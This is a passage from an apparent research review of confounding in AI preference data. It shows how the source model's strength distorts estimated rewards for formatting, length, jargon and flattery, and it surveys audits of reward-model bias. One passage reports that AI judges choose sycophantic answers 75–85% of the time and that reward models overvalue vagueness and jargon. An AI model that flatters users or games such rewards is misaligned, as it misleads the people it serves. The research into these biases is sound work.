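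Remeli and Hardt traced part of this agreement to a fault they call echo, in which a model keeps repeating itself after giving its answer. On one benchmark, the share of answers with echo ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 98% for a tiny Qwen model, and models that echoed tended to be less accurate. To test whether echo itself affected the judge, they added it to answers that didn't have it. This lowered an answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both were wrong, but had no clear effect when only one was right.

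Echo therefore separates strong models from weak ones and also affects judgments directly. Controlling for it would remove useful information about accuracy from the ranking. The same may be true of some formatting on Compar:IA, which would explain why adjustment didn't bring the ranking closer to the benchmarks.

Style adjustment changed far more on Compar:IA, where 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten ranks after the full adjustment. This is probably largely because Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracies differed by at least one percentage point, while Compar:IA has many models with nearly equal ratings, so a small change in rating can move a model past a dozen others. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one model by 24 ranks, but the adjusted ratings still correlated at 0.985 with the originals, and the two versions predicted different winners in only 5.3% of votes. The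 studies also used different judges and tasks. Remeli and Hardt asked AI judges which answer was more likely to be correct, while Compar:IA's visitors vote for whichever answer they prefer, on any subject.

A stable ranking is weak evidence of what a reward model would learn from the same comparisons. In the flattery example, the strong model comes first with or without the adjustment, but the pooled coefficient for flattery is +0.80 when the true value is −0.40. A ranking averages over thousands of answers by each model, so it can be right even if the coefficients for individual features are badly wrong. The benchmark comparisons test the models' strengths, but a reward model depends on the feature coefficients, so these comparisons aren't evidence against adjusting for the source model when the aim is to estimate what voters like.

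### What votes cannot separate

Adjusting for the source model shows that a large part of the pooled association between bold text and votes came from differences between models. The remaining association doesn't show that voters want bold text, because a model may use more of it in its better answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so a hard question can't favour one side by itself, but one model may happen to give a more complete answer.

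In the PRISM ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative. That perception had almost no relation to the density of numbers and names in an answer, which was meant to measure how informative it was. Participants may have taken length as a sign of substance, or the longer answers may have contained more facts that this crude measure missed. A reward for length would be a mistake in the first case and partly deserved in the second.

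More votes would narrow the intervals around these estimates but would not settle which explanation is right. Zilinskas and colleagues propose that arenas test formatting by randomly adding or removing it without changing the words. Length is harder to test this way because lengthening an answer adds either content or padding.

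## Comparisons between two answers from the same model

The regressions in the last two sections use existing votes. A developer who is still collecting data can instead sample both answers in each pair from the same source model. That model's strength then helps both answers equally, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it.

### How the model's strength cancels

If model m wrote both answers, the regression with a coefficient for each source model becomes

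log-odds that A beats B = (β_m + γ·z_A) − (β_m + γ·z_B) = γ·(z_A − z_B).

The model's strength β_m cancels out of the comparison. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, points out that a constant shared by both scores cancels even if it depends on the prompt. Comparing answers from the same model therefore also removes leads that vary by prompt, which a single fixed effect per model can't do. Unannounced version changes are harmless too, as long as the same version wrote both answers.

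In the flattery example, same-model pairs give a slightly more precise estimate than cross-model pairs. Out of 1,000 same-model pairs, split evenly between the strong and the weak model, about 370 contain exactly one flattering answer, which wins 40% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of flattery runs from −0.61 to −0.19, compared with −0.67 to −0.13 for 1,000 cross-model pairs and a coefficient for each model. The interval is narrower because answers from the same model are more evenly matched, and a comparison that one answer is very likely to win provides little information about style.

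The cancellation also works when the reward model is a large language model that can recognise an answer's source from its text. In a same-model pair, any bonus for a recognised source goes to both answers and leaves the loss unchanged. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't encourage a source bonus, but it doesn't directly remove an existing one either.

### Pairing models of similar strength

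Pairing different models that are about equally strong also reduces the confounding and keeps more variety in the answers, but the match has to be very close. In the flattery example, keeping the error below 0.1 log-odds requires a lead of no more than about 0.12, meaning the stronger model wins at most 53% of the time when both answers are equally flattering. Matching on raw win rates also hides part of the true effect, as it did in Liu's analysis of Chatbot Arena.

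Two models can also be equally strong on average but differ in strength on particular prompts. Suppose judges don't care about lists. Model A leads model B by 1 log-odds on how-to questions, where A uses lists in 80% of its answers, and trails by the same amount on personal questions, where A uses them in 20%. Model B uses lists in half its answers to both kinds of question. Overall, the models are equally strong and use lists equally often, but when only one answer in a pair contains a list, that answer wins 64% of the time. It would win 50% of the time if both answers came from the same model.

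Matching the answers on a visible feature leaves other differences in place. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* found a large length gap between the two models in its Qwen and Gemma pairs but not in its Olmo 2 pairs, where other differences in style still separated the models. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, studied human choices between descriptions of the emotions in video clips, with each pair written by two of seven AI systems. A predictor given only the identities of the two systems scored 65.5 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy. On the 310 pairs of similar length, it still scored 63.6, while a predictor based on length fell from 56.1 to 40.0.

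Yang and colleagues recommend source-balanced pairing, in which the two systems in each match-up have equal numbers of wins. A developer could achieve this by discarding some of the stronger system's wins. In the flattery example, the weak model wins 217 of the 1,000 cross-model pairs, so the developer would keep those and a random 217 of the strong model's 783 wins. The pooled coefficient for flattery would then be −0.22, compared with +0.80 before balancing and a true value of −0.40. Balancing corrects the sign but understates the effect by nearly half, because the strong model's extra flattery has already reduced its win total. It also discards more than half of the data.

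### Features that differ and features that win

Movva and colleagues analysed seven preference datasets, some pairing answers from the same model and others pairing answers from different models. They distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between the two answers, from its expressed preferences, which are the features associated with the preferred answer.

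To find the features, Movva and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using an average of 4 active features out of 32. For each feature, GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which the feature was strong and proposed a description such as "uses emojis". A smaller model checked each description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped those that failed. They then ran a logistic regression of the votes on each feature, controlling only for the difference in word count. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might otherwise have dominated the votes.

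The table gives some of the results. The change in win rate is the win rate of answers that have more of a feature than their rival minus the win rate of answers that have less, at equal length. A change of +19 points therefore means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time.

| Dataset | Source models in a pair | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
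|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Different | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Different | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| PRISM | Different in first turns, same in later turns | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Different in first turns, same in later turns | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
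| Community Alignment | Same | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Same | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Mostly same | Uncertain or evasive instead of direct | −14 | 23% |

PRISM's answers vary in style, while Community Alignment's vary in topic. This difference probably comes from the source models, since annotators in both projects received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. For example, one PRISM answer gives substantive information about abortion and another is a refusal. Community Alignment's answers all come from one Llama model and differ in whether they cover luxury or budget travel, or whether they give practical steps or advice on mindset. None of Community Alignment's 31 features concerns refusals.

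The features that vary in PRISM are also the most likely to be affected by between-model confounding. Kirk and colleagues note that some of their 21 models were at a disadvantage because they had been tuned to follow instructions but not to chat. If those models also gave the briefest answers, part of the 44-point advantage for informative answers comes from the models' other weaknesses. Movva and colleagues may have strengthened this effect by keeping only the top-rated and bottom-rated answers from each turn, since these will often come from a strong and a weak model. But they say annotators ranked four models per turn, which is true only of first turns. If their sample also includes later turns, both answers come from the same model in about 70% of its pairs, and the PRISM figures mostly describe differences within models.

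### Formatting with and without different models

The 19-point advantage for formatting on Chatbot Arena is a pooled figure, because the regression controls for length but not for the source model. On Compar:IA, 59% of the association between bold text and winning disappeared once the regression included the models. If the same share disappeared on Chatbot Arena, the 19 points would shrink to about 8. That is a rough guess, but the released vote data include both models' names, so an analyst could add the missing model coefficients to the regression.

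The 31-point penalty for refusals is also estimated from pooled data. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and recalculated the ratings. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and newer models with high ratings tended to lose the most, which suggests that they refuse less often. If those models also write better answers in general, the penalty partly reflects the lower overall quality of answers from models that refuse more often.

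Differences in strength between models can't explain the preference for lists in Community Alignment. When one answer uses lists and the other is in prose, the list wins about 74% of the time. This is larger than the pooled advantage on Chatbot Arena, but comparing the two figures doesn't show how much pooling inflates or shrinks the effect, because they measure different features and come from different annotators and questions. The contrast between lists and prose is also sharper than the contrast between more and less formatting.

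The instructions given to the Llama model are still a possible confounder. According to Zhang and colleagues, the default answer in each first turn came from the instruction "Keep responses short while still answering fully". If that answer used lists more often and also stayed closer to the question, a preference for its relevance would look like a preference for lists. Relevance matters a great deal to these annotators, since direct, practical answers had a 36-point advantage over answers that turned the question into an ethical or social one. An analyst could check this by using only later turns, where all four answers came from the same instruction.

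Annotators also disagree about lists more than about any other feature in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Since everyone compared answers from the same model, this disagreement probably reflects taste rather than the mix of models each person saw.

In HH-RLHF, the dislike of uncertain or evasive answers probably isn't mainly a between-model effect either. Only about one comparison in seven comes from the online split, which routinely mixes models. A reward model trained on these data could learn to favour confident answers even if its developers removed the online split.

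Movva and colleagues also compared their features with a reward model trained on the same votes. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena, 77% on PRISM, about 70% on Community Alignment and 30% on HH-RLHF. One would expect this order if broad differences in style contributed more to predicting votes in cross-model data. The evidence is weak, though, because the datasets differ in many other ways, and the features may miss details that matter for particular prompts.

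### PRISM's first and later turns

PRISM allows a more direct comparison because the same participants judged both cross-model and same-model pairs. In the first turn of each conversation they compared answers from different models, and in later turns they compared two answers from the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues count 27,172 turns in 8,011 conversations, which leaves 19,161 later turns with one same-model pair each.

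An analyst could fit the same regression to the first-turn pairs without model coefficients, to the first-turn pairs with them, and to the later pairs. If pooling inflates the reward for a feature, the unadjusted first-turn estimate should be higher than the other two, which should roughly agree. Chen, Zheng and Zhu have already estimated the adjusted first-turn figure for length. Fitting the later pairs would show whether the extra points per word are similar when one model writes both answers. Kirk and colleagues found higher PRISM scores for longer answers and lower scores for refusals, but their regression didn't include model coefficients, which they recommended adding.

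Several other things change after the first turn, however:

- **The mix of models.** Popular models write most of the later answers. A participant who likes long answers will also tend to continue with a wordy model, and one who likes short answers with a brief one.
- **The conversation.** Later messages are follow-ups, and the model can see its own earlier answer, which may fix its style. On Compar:IA, the association between bold text and winning was much weaker in longer conversations even after adjusting for the source model.
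- **The size of the differences.** The two answers are more alike than in the first turn and get closer ratings, and the average rating is higher.

The last change makes win rates hard to compare. If participants choose almost at random between similar answers, every coefficient in a regression on choices will shrink, whether or not the first-turn estimate was confounded. Shrinkage only in the features that separate strong models from weak ones would be better evidence of confounding. PRISM's slider ratings help because random noise in a rating doesn't bias the estimated number of points per extra word. The upper limit of the scale can still compress differences between high ratings, so the comparison also needs a check on conversations with lower ratings.

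An analyst can reduce the other problems by using only second turns, giving each source model the same weight as in the first turn, and comparing answers of similar length in both turns. Follow-up questions would still differ from opening ones.

### What same-model pairs leave unsolved

A model's better answers may also be its longer ones, so the estimated effect of length can still include the effect of useful content, as it can in a regression that adjusts for the source model.

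The bias can also go the other way. PRISM capped answers at 200 or 256 tokens, depending on the model, and some participants complained that answers ended abruptly. Among answers by the same model, the longest were the most likely to hit the cap, so a dislike of unfinished answers could look like a dislike of length.

Sustainability in Community Alignment is a real example of a misleading association within one model. Answers that emphasise it lose heavily, but 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so Movva and colleagues doubt that indifference to the environment explains the losses. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what users asked. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. A reward model trained on such comparisons could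 learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

Similar answers are also harder to judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels can become noisy and expensive when the pairs are too similar, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models fitted PRISM's same-model pairs less well than its cross-model ones. Pairs that differ less in a feature also provide less information about its effect. If same-model answers differ in length by a third as much as cross-model answers, an analyst needs roughly nine times as many pairs to estimate the effect of an extra word equally precisely. The flattery example doesn't need these extra pairs because both models vary a lot from answer to answer.

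Preference pairs can't be used to learn what judges think of a feature that never varies within a pair. None of the 24 features that Movva and colleagues could describe reliably in HH-RLHF involves formatting, so the dataset probably contains little evidence about bold text or lists. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the same problem for values. They had GPT-4o label answers to PRISM prompts by how traditional their values were, then used the labels to train a small Llama model with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When one model had written all the answers without special instructions, the trained model's answers were judged more traditional than the original's only 48.9% of the time. The figure was 56.3% with PRISM's answers from 21 models and 81.2% with answers from one model told to represent diverse values.

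Asking one model for varied answers therefore restores some of the variation that same-model sampling loses. But the developer chooses what to vary, and the instruction can introduce new associations, as it did in the sustainability answers. For a feature such as bold text, it would be safer to vary the formatting instruction at random, separately from any instruction about content.

Preferences learned from one model's answers may not apply to another's. On Compar:IA, for example, answers with lists won more often among weak models but not among strong ones. This matters for Community Alignment, which contains only answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. There is also some evidence that training data affect how a reward model scores particular models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models trained on preference data from the Tülu project favoured Tülu answers more than did reward models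 trained on another dataset. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how closely rewards follow the typical style of individual language models, and found that this accounts for only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4–16% for some models.

Same-model pairs from many source models would cover a wider range of styles. They still wouldn't show how to rank one model's answers against another's when the answers differ in features that are constant within each model, because adding a separate constant to each model's scores doesn't change the fit to same-model data. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest evaluating reward models on answers from source models that were absent from training. For a reward model trained on same-model pairs, that test should include cross-model pairs in which each model wins equally often, so that recognising the stronger model doesn't help.

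## Do trained reward models recognise the source model?

Reward models could in principle recognise the source model from the text alone, and several groups of researchers have found that trained reward models' scores depend on which model wrote the answer. This alone doesn't show that pooled data inflated the scores. A reward model may favour one model's answers because they are better, because they resemble text its own base model would write, or because its training data linked that model's habits with winning comparisons.

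### How closely scores follow the source

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for the source model's influence in what reward models memorise. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 25 subsets of PRISM, chosen so that each pair was in 20 of them. For every pair, they calculated the average probability the reward models gave to the actual winner, separately for models that had trained on the pair and models that had not. The difference between these averages is the pair's counterfactual memorisation, which measures how much the prediction improves when the pair is in the training data. They repeated the procedure with the English-language part of Community Alignment.

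To explain the averages, they annotated every answer with 84 features, such as length, emotional tone, politeness and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' records, including the names of PRISM's source models, and trained a small neural network to predict the averages from all of this. They then computed SHAP values, which measure how far each feature moves the network's prediction for a pair away from its average prediction. The table shows the average size of these values in PRISM; only the relative sizes matter.

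| Group of features | Pair in training | Pair not in training | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source models | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the participant's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The source models come first in every column, although the reward models never saw their names. The average rewards also ranked the 21 models much as the participants' ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. When a usually preferred model lost, reward models that had not trained on the pair predicted the result badly, especially if the winner was one of the least popular models. Reward models that had trained on the pair did much better, so they had memorised many of these exceptions. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter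 model gave nearly the same ranking of feature groups.

The ranking is less secure than the table suggests. The paper also reports how much each group of features explains by itself. The source models explain 12% of the variation for pairs not in training and only 2% of the variation in memorisation, while the rating gap explains 30% and 21%. But length and complexity explain almost nothing on this measure, which is hard to reconcile with their large SHAP values. The rating gap is also important partly because the training loss for PRISM included it. The reward models trained for three passes over the data, although their accuracy on new pairs was highest after one (65%, compared with 63% after three). Reward models trained for a single pass would probably memorise less.

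A reward model can also favour one model's style in answers that other models wrote. *One Bias After Another* measures this with ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each answer, the researchers computed the average log-probability per byte under one of these models and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means the answer is more typical of that model than of the others. They correlated this value with the reward across 4,800 answers by 24 models, using the preferred and the rejected answer to each of 2,400 prompts.

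For each of the five reward models tested, the ten rank correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in size, and some were 0.2 to 0.4. Some were negative, so reward models penalise certain styles and reward others. Squaring the correlations gives the 1% and 4–16% of variation mentioned earlier. With a correlation of 0.3, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical of a model would rank about 0.3 standard deviations higher.

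The correlations remained when the researchers changed the comparison group or measured log-probability per token. But the method requires access to a model's probabilities, so it can't cover the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose answers are common in preference data.

### Whether the favoured models earn their scores

Neither result rules out that the favoured answers were better. In PRISM, even a perfectly calibrated reward model would do badly on upsets. Suppose one model beats another 70% of the time and the reward model predicts this rate exactly. It then gives the actual winner a 70% chance when the stronger model wins and a 30% chance when the weaker one wins. If training on the pairs raises both figures to 95%, counterfactual memorization is 25 points for expected results and 65 points for upsets. The pattern Verhoeven and colleagues found therefore shows that the reward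 models learned the models' average strengths, but not whether they inferred those strengths from good content or from style.

A better check would compare pairs from the same match-up. If the reward model responds to content, its score difference should help predict which of the stronger model's answers will lose. If it only recognises the source models, it should do no better within a match-up than a predictor given only the models' names. The overall accuracy of 63% doesn't distinguish these cases, because it mixes cross-model and same-model pairs.

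The style correlations have a similar weakness, because *One Bias After Another* doesn't control for answer quality. An answer with sound reasoning may be relatively more likely under a model that reasons well. Xu and colleagues' reward, also based on the ratio between two models' probabilities, often picked the better answer when one of the models was clearly stronger.

The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, but training on pairs of answers to the same prompt doesn't determine how highly that prompt's answers score overall. If a reward model happens to score answers to mathematics prompts highly, and these answers are relatively typical of a Qwen model, reward will correlate with Qwen's style even if style never changes which answer scores higher. Comparing the two answers to each prompt would avoid this problem.

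Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, used human votes to account for quality. They used five reward models to score 24 language models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, then compared the language models' average scores with their Chatbot Arena ratings. The two were strongly correlated, but some language models scored far higher than their ratings warranted.

The most extreme case was the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 tuned with SimPO, a preference-optimization method related to DPO. According to the Arena ratings, this model should beat GPT-4o-mini about 42% of the time. The published figures imply that the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gave it a win rate of 79%, and the other four reward models between 51% and 74%.

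Zhu and colleagues express such errors as a share of the largest possible error. The results below are for Skywork's reward model, with GPT-4o-mini as the opponent in each case.

| Language model | Error (0 = none, 1 = largest possible) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B after SimPO | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 |

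The error is much smaller for the ordinary 9-billion-parameter Gemma model than for the SimPO version, so the problem isn't a general bias toward Gemma models. When the researchers scored all 228 models with answers on AlpacaEval, other small models trained with preference optimization also ranked unusually high. They suspect that shared training methods or datasets are the cause. Preference optimization trains a model to write the kind of answers that were preferred in a dataset or scored highly by another reward model, so its answers may score well even with a reward model that wasn't trained on them.

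The Arena ratings are an imperfect standard because Arena voters wrote their own prompts, while the reward models scored answers to AlpacaEval prompts. AlpacaEval's AI judge also preferred the SimPO model, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 72% against the baseline model, compared with 51% for GPT-4o-mini. The reward models may have learned this preference from training labels written by AI judges, or the SimPO model may be better on these prompts. Either could explain part of the gap without confounding between models.

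Like the rankings discussed earlier, average scores can be right even when the rewards for individual features are wrong. A reward model that only recognised source models, and had learned their strengths from Arena votes, would match the ratings well for every model in its training data.

### Familiarity with the base model

A reward model may also favour text like that of the language model it was built from. *RewardBench 2* tests this with reward models built from Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Qwen 2.5 models. Each reward model ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. The researchers compared ranks because different reward models score on different scales.

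Reward models built from Tülu ranked Tülu's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Llama and Qwen. This preference was slight but statistically significant. Since every reward model ranked the same answers, differences in quality between Tülu's answers and Qwen's can't explain it. The preference also remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, so the base model has an effect independent of that data.

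The design is well suited to isolating this effect, but it would miss a bias that all the reward models share. If they had all learned from pooled training data to reward the bold text in Llama's answers, they would all rank those answers too high, and comparing the reward models with one another would not reveal the bias.

The base model also mattered when the researchers used the reward models to train an assistant. The assistant started as a Tülu model that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Nine reward models built from Tülu and trained on similar prompts raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they scored higher on *RewardBench 2* itself. *One Bias After Another* suggests that a preference for familiar styles may explain part of this difference. For that to be true, the bonus for Tülu's style would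 have to vary between the assistant's answers, because a fixed bonus would apply equally to all of them.

### What the training data add

Training on Tülu preference data made reward models favour Tülu's answers more. The data include answers by a Tülu model, so the reward models could have learned that model's style from the winning answers. But developers also used the data to train a later Tülu model, which may have learned to write the kind of answers preferred in the data. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the reward models and the later Tülu model were trained on the same data.

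Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence of how a model's win rate affects the apparent value of features common in its answers. They collected answers from the SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini to 20,000 prompts and used Skywork's reward model to pick the winners. They then added a constant to every SimPO answer's score so that the SimPO model's win rate matched the Arena ratings, and picked the winners again. The table shows the ratio of each feature's occurrences in winning answers to its occurrences in losing ones.

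| Feature | Original winners | Winners after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 2.38 | 0.61 |
| Bold text | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| Exclamation marks | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Lists | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The answers were the same in both columns, and nobody had reassessed whether emojis improved them. Emojis went from being associated with wins to being associated with losses because the SimPO model, which used more of them, now won less often. A reward model trained on either set of labels could learn to reward or penalise emojis mostly because of one model's win rate.

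Training on the adjusted labels raised the reward model's accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench from 68.7% to 73.9%, while training on the original labels raised it only to 68.9%. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers to subtly wrong ones in varying styles. The reward model's scores for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large also moved closer to their Arena ratings, although neither model had been part of the adjustment. This suggests that the reward model changed how it scored features that many models share, rather than learning to mark down one model.

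But the adjustment corrects only the model's average. After the adjustment, the SimPO model loses more often than it wins, so any habit it shows more often than GPT-4o-mini does gets a penalty, including habits that people like. To find the right value for emojis, the researchers would need to compare SimPO answers with and without them.

They also trained the reward model on 55,000 real Chatbot Arena votes. The error for the SimPO model fell only from 0.64 to 0.46, and the average RM-Bench score dropped from 69.9 to 60.4. They attribute this partly to the small number of votes on models like the SimPO version. If the error came from rewarding traits typical of strong models, pooled votes would also do little to fix it, because responses with those traits win in the Arena data too.

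Reward models can learn other peculiarities of a dataset even when one model wrote all the answers. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models did much worse on new pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these annotators came from a second wave of recruitment, and the team concludes that the reward models had memorised an artefact of data collection. Alternatively, these annotators may have had different tastes, which a reward model couldn't predict without seeing their choices.

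### Source models left out of training

The audits differ in which explanations they can separate.

| Audit | Rules out real quality? | Rules out familiarity with the base model? | Detects habits rewarded because of pooled data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting errors from source models (Verhoeven and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Correlating reward with model style (*One Bias After Another*) | No | No | No |
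| Comparing scores with human ratings (Zhu and colleagues) | On average, if the prompts are similar | No | Only for models that training did not cover |
| Comparing reward models on the same answers (*RewardBench 2*) | Yes | It measures this effect | Only where training data differ |
| Testing on source models left out of training, with human votes | Yes | If repeated with another base model | Yes, if style and strength diverge |

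Verhoeven and colleagues recommend the last of these tests but didn't run it. They split PRISM by participant, so every reward model's training data included all 21 source models. A developer could instead remove all of one model's answers, train a reward model on the rest and then predict the excluded model's results against the others. Each model appears in roughly a tenth of the first-turn pairs, so little training data would be lost. Repeating this for every model would take 21 training runs, fewer than the 25 the researchers used.

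The key result is the direction of the error for each omitted model. If the reward model responds to real quality, its predicted win rates should be close to the actual ones. If it has learned to reward the habits of strong models, it should overrate weak models that share those habits and underrate strong models that don't.

Suppose we add a third model to the flattery example, as weak as the weak model but flattering in 70% of its answers, like the strong one. A reward model that detects only flattery, trained on the original cross-model pairs, would predict that the third model beats the weak one 60% of the time. Judges, who mildly dislike flattery, would prefer the third model only 45% of the time.

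The reward model could also misjudge the omitted model's answers because they are unfamiliar or because they resemble text from the reward model's base model. Unfamiliarity should make its predictions less accurate, but gives no reason to expect it to overrate weak models that write like strong ones in particular. Training a second reward model from a different base would show how much of the error depends on the base.

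Leaving out one model at a time may be too lenient a test if related models stay in the training data. A reward model that has learned to score certain traits of a large Llama model's responses highly can also reward those traits in responses from a smaller Llama model that was absent from training. Leaving out whole families would be a stricter test, but it would leave fewer groups to compare.

A reward model can do well on omitted models without judging content. If the omitted models are strong and write like other strong models, rewarding their habits will still predict their wins. The most informative models are those whose style and strength don't match, such as a mediocre model with polished formatting or an excellent one that writes plainly. PRISM's 21 models may include only a few of these. A developer could create more by asking a weak model to imitate a strong model's formatting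 and a strong model to write without formatting.

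## Edited answers and the cases of flattery and confidence

A more direct way to test a reward is to compare the scores of an edited pair, meaning an answer and a copy that a researcher has changed in one feature, for instance by adding a compliment to the user. Both versions answer the same prompt with the same underlying advice, so a stronger model's better content can't explain a difference in their scores.

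In the flattery example, a reward model that had learned the pooled coefficient would score the copy with the compliment 0.80 points higher and give it a 69% chance of winning, but judges would choose it only 40% of the time. Comparing reward models with people on the same edited pairs therefore measures the error in a reward but doesn't identify its cause. The cause could be pooled data, biased labels from an AI judge, or a tendency of the base model.

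Edits can also change more than the researcher intends. Deleting the bold markers in an answer leaves every word in place, but making it longer or more technical requires rewriting, which researchers usually leave to a language model. That model may correct mistakes, add facts or smooth the wording, and the rewrite will carry some of the model's own style. If GPT-4o rewrites one of two copies of a Llama answer, comparing the copies is close to comparing answers from two different models.

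In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, an ICLR 2026 paper, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by rewriting each answer twice. A language model first adds the feature to the answer, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researchers compare these two versions and leave out the original. Both versions carry the language model's style, though one was rewritten once and the other twice.

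### Five edited features

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each and had GPT-4o both write and rewrite the answers. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions express an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the vagueness questions are about research on language processing.

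Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, except for the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork preference data, which combines several datasets.

| Feature | What the edit adds | Reward models chose the edited answer | People chose it |
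|---|---|---|---|
| Length | More words | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Lists | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | Technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | Many general points instead of a few specific ones | About 61% | Much less often |

The reward models favored lists no more than people did, so the large reward for lists is not an error in this test, but they overvalued length, jargon and vagueness. With 100 pairs per feature, the human percentages have a margin of error of up to ten points, but the gaps for length and jargon are about 26 points.

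Over all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on 12.6% of pairs for structure and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. If reward models and people had chosen independently at the rates in the table, they would have disagreed on about 49% of jargon pairs. The reward models therefore did not help identify the few cases where people wanted technical language. For sycophancy, the overall rates were similar, but the reward models still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs, so similar averages can hide many wrong scores. Some of this disagreement is noise, because the human judges often disagreed among themselves, most of all about length.

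Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human judges with models like these could therefore introduce a reward for flattery even if every answer came from the same model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data for the origin of the reward models' preferences. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it was the only structured one in its pair, and 54.4% when it was the only one containing jargon.

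Jargon looks the most like a case of confounding. It won slightly more than half of its contests in the training data but only 20.9% in the edited pairs, and the reward models' 47.5% is much closer to the first figure. Its wins in the training data may have come from something that accompanies jargon in ordinary answers and that the edits removed, possibly the strength of the models that use more of it. But a single model might also use more technical terms in its more thorough answers, and the analysis doesn't account for which model wrote each training answer. The crowdworkers may also have had less use for technical language than the people who labelled the Skywork data.

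The training sample explains the rewards for length and vagueness less well. People disliked both traits in the edited pairs, and each trait's correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small irregularities in their data, but this doesn't explain why the rewards would be the opposite of the preferences in the labels.

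They then tried to correct the rewards with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner to the edited loser. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but the 3.4-point drop for length could be due to chance. The models' scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

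Disagreement rose slightly for structure (to 17.3%) and sycophancy (to 44.4%), though these changes could be due to chance. The reward models had not overvalued either feature, and the method can only lower a reward. In the new pairs, the feature always appears in an answer that had already lost, so these pairs don't show how much people like or dislike it.

The new pairs have their own source confound. GPT-4o rewrote every losing answer and none of the winning ones, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalizing GPT-4o's style. The evaluation wouldn't reveal this, since GPT-4o wrote both answers in every test pair. Having GPT-4o rewrite the winning answers too, with an instruction to leave the feature out, would remove the confound.

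### Style against correctness in RM-Bench

None of these pairs has a correct answer that should be preferred regardless of style. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built around such answers. Each of its 1,327 questions has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per question.

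| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that responded only to style would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. One that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

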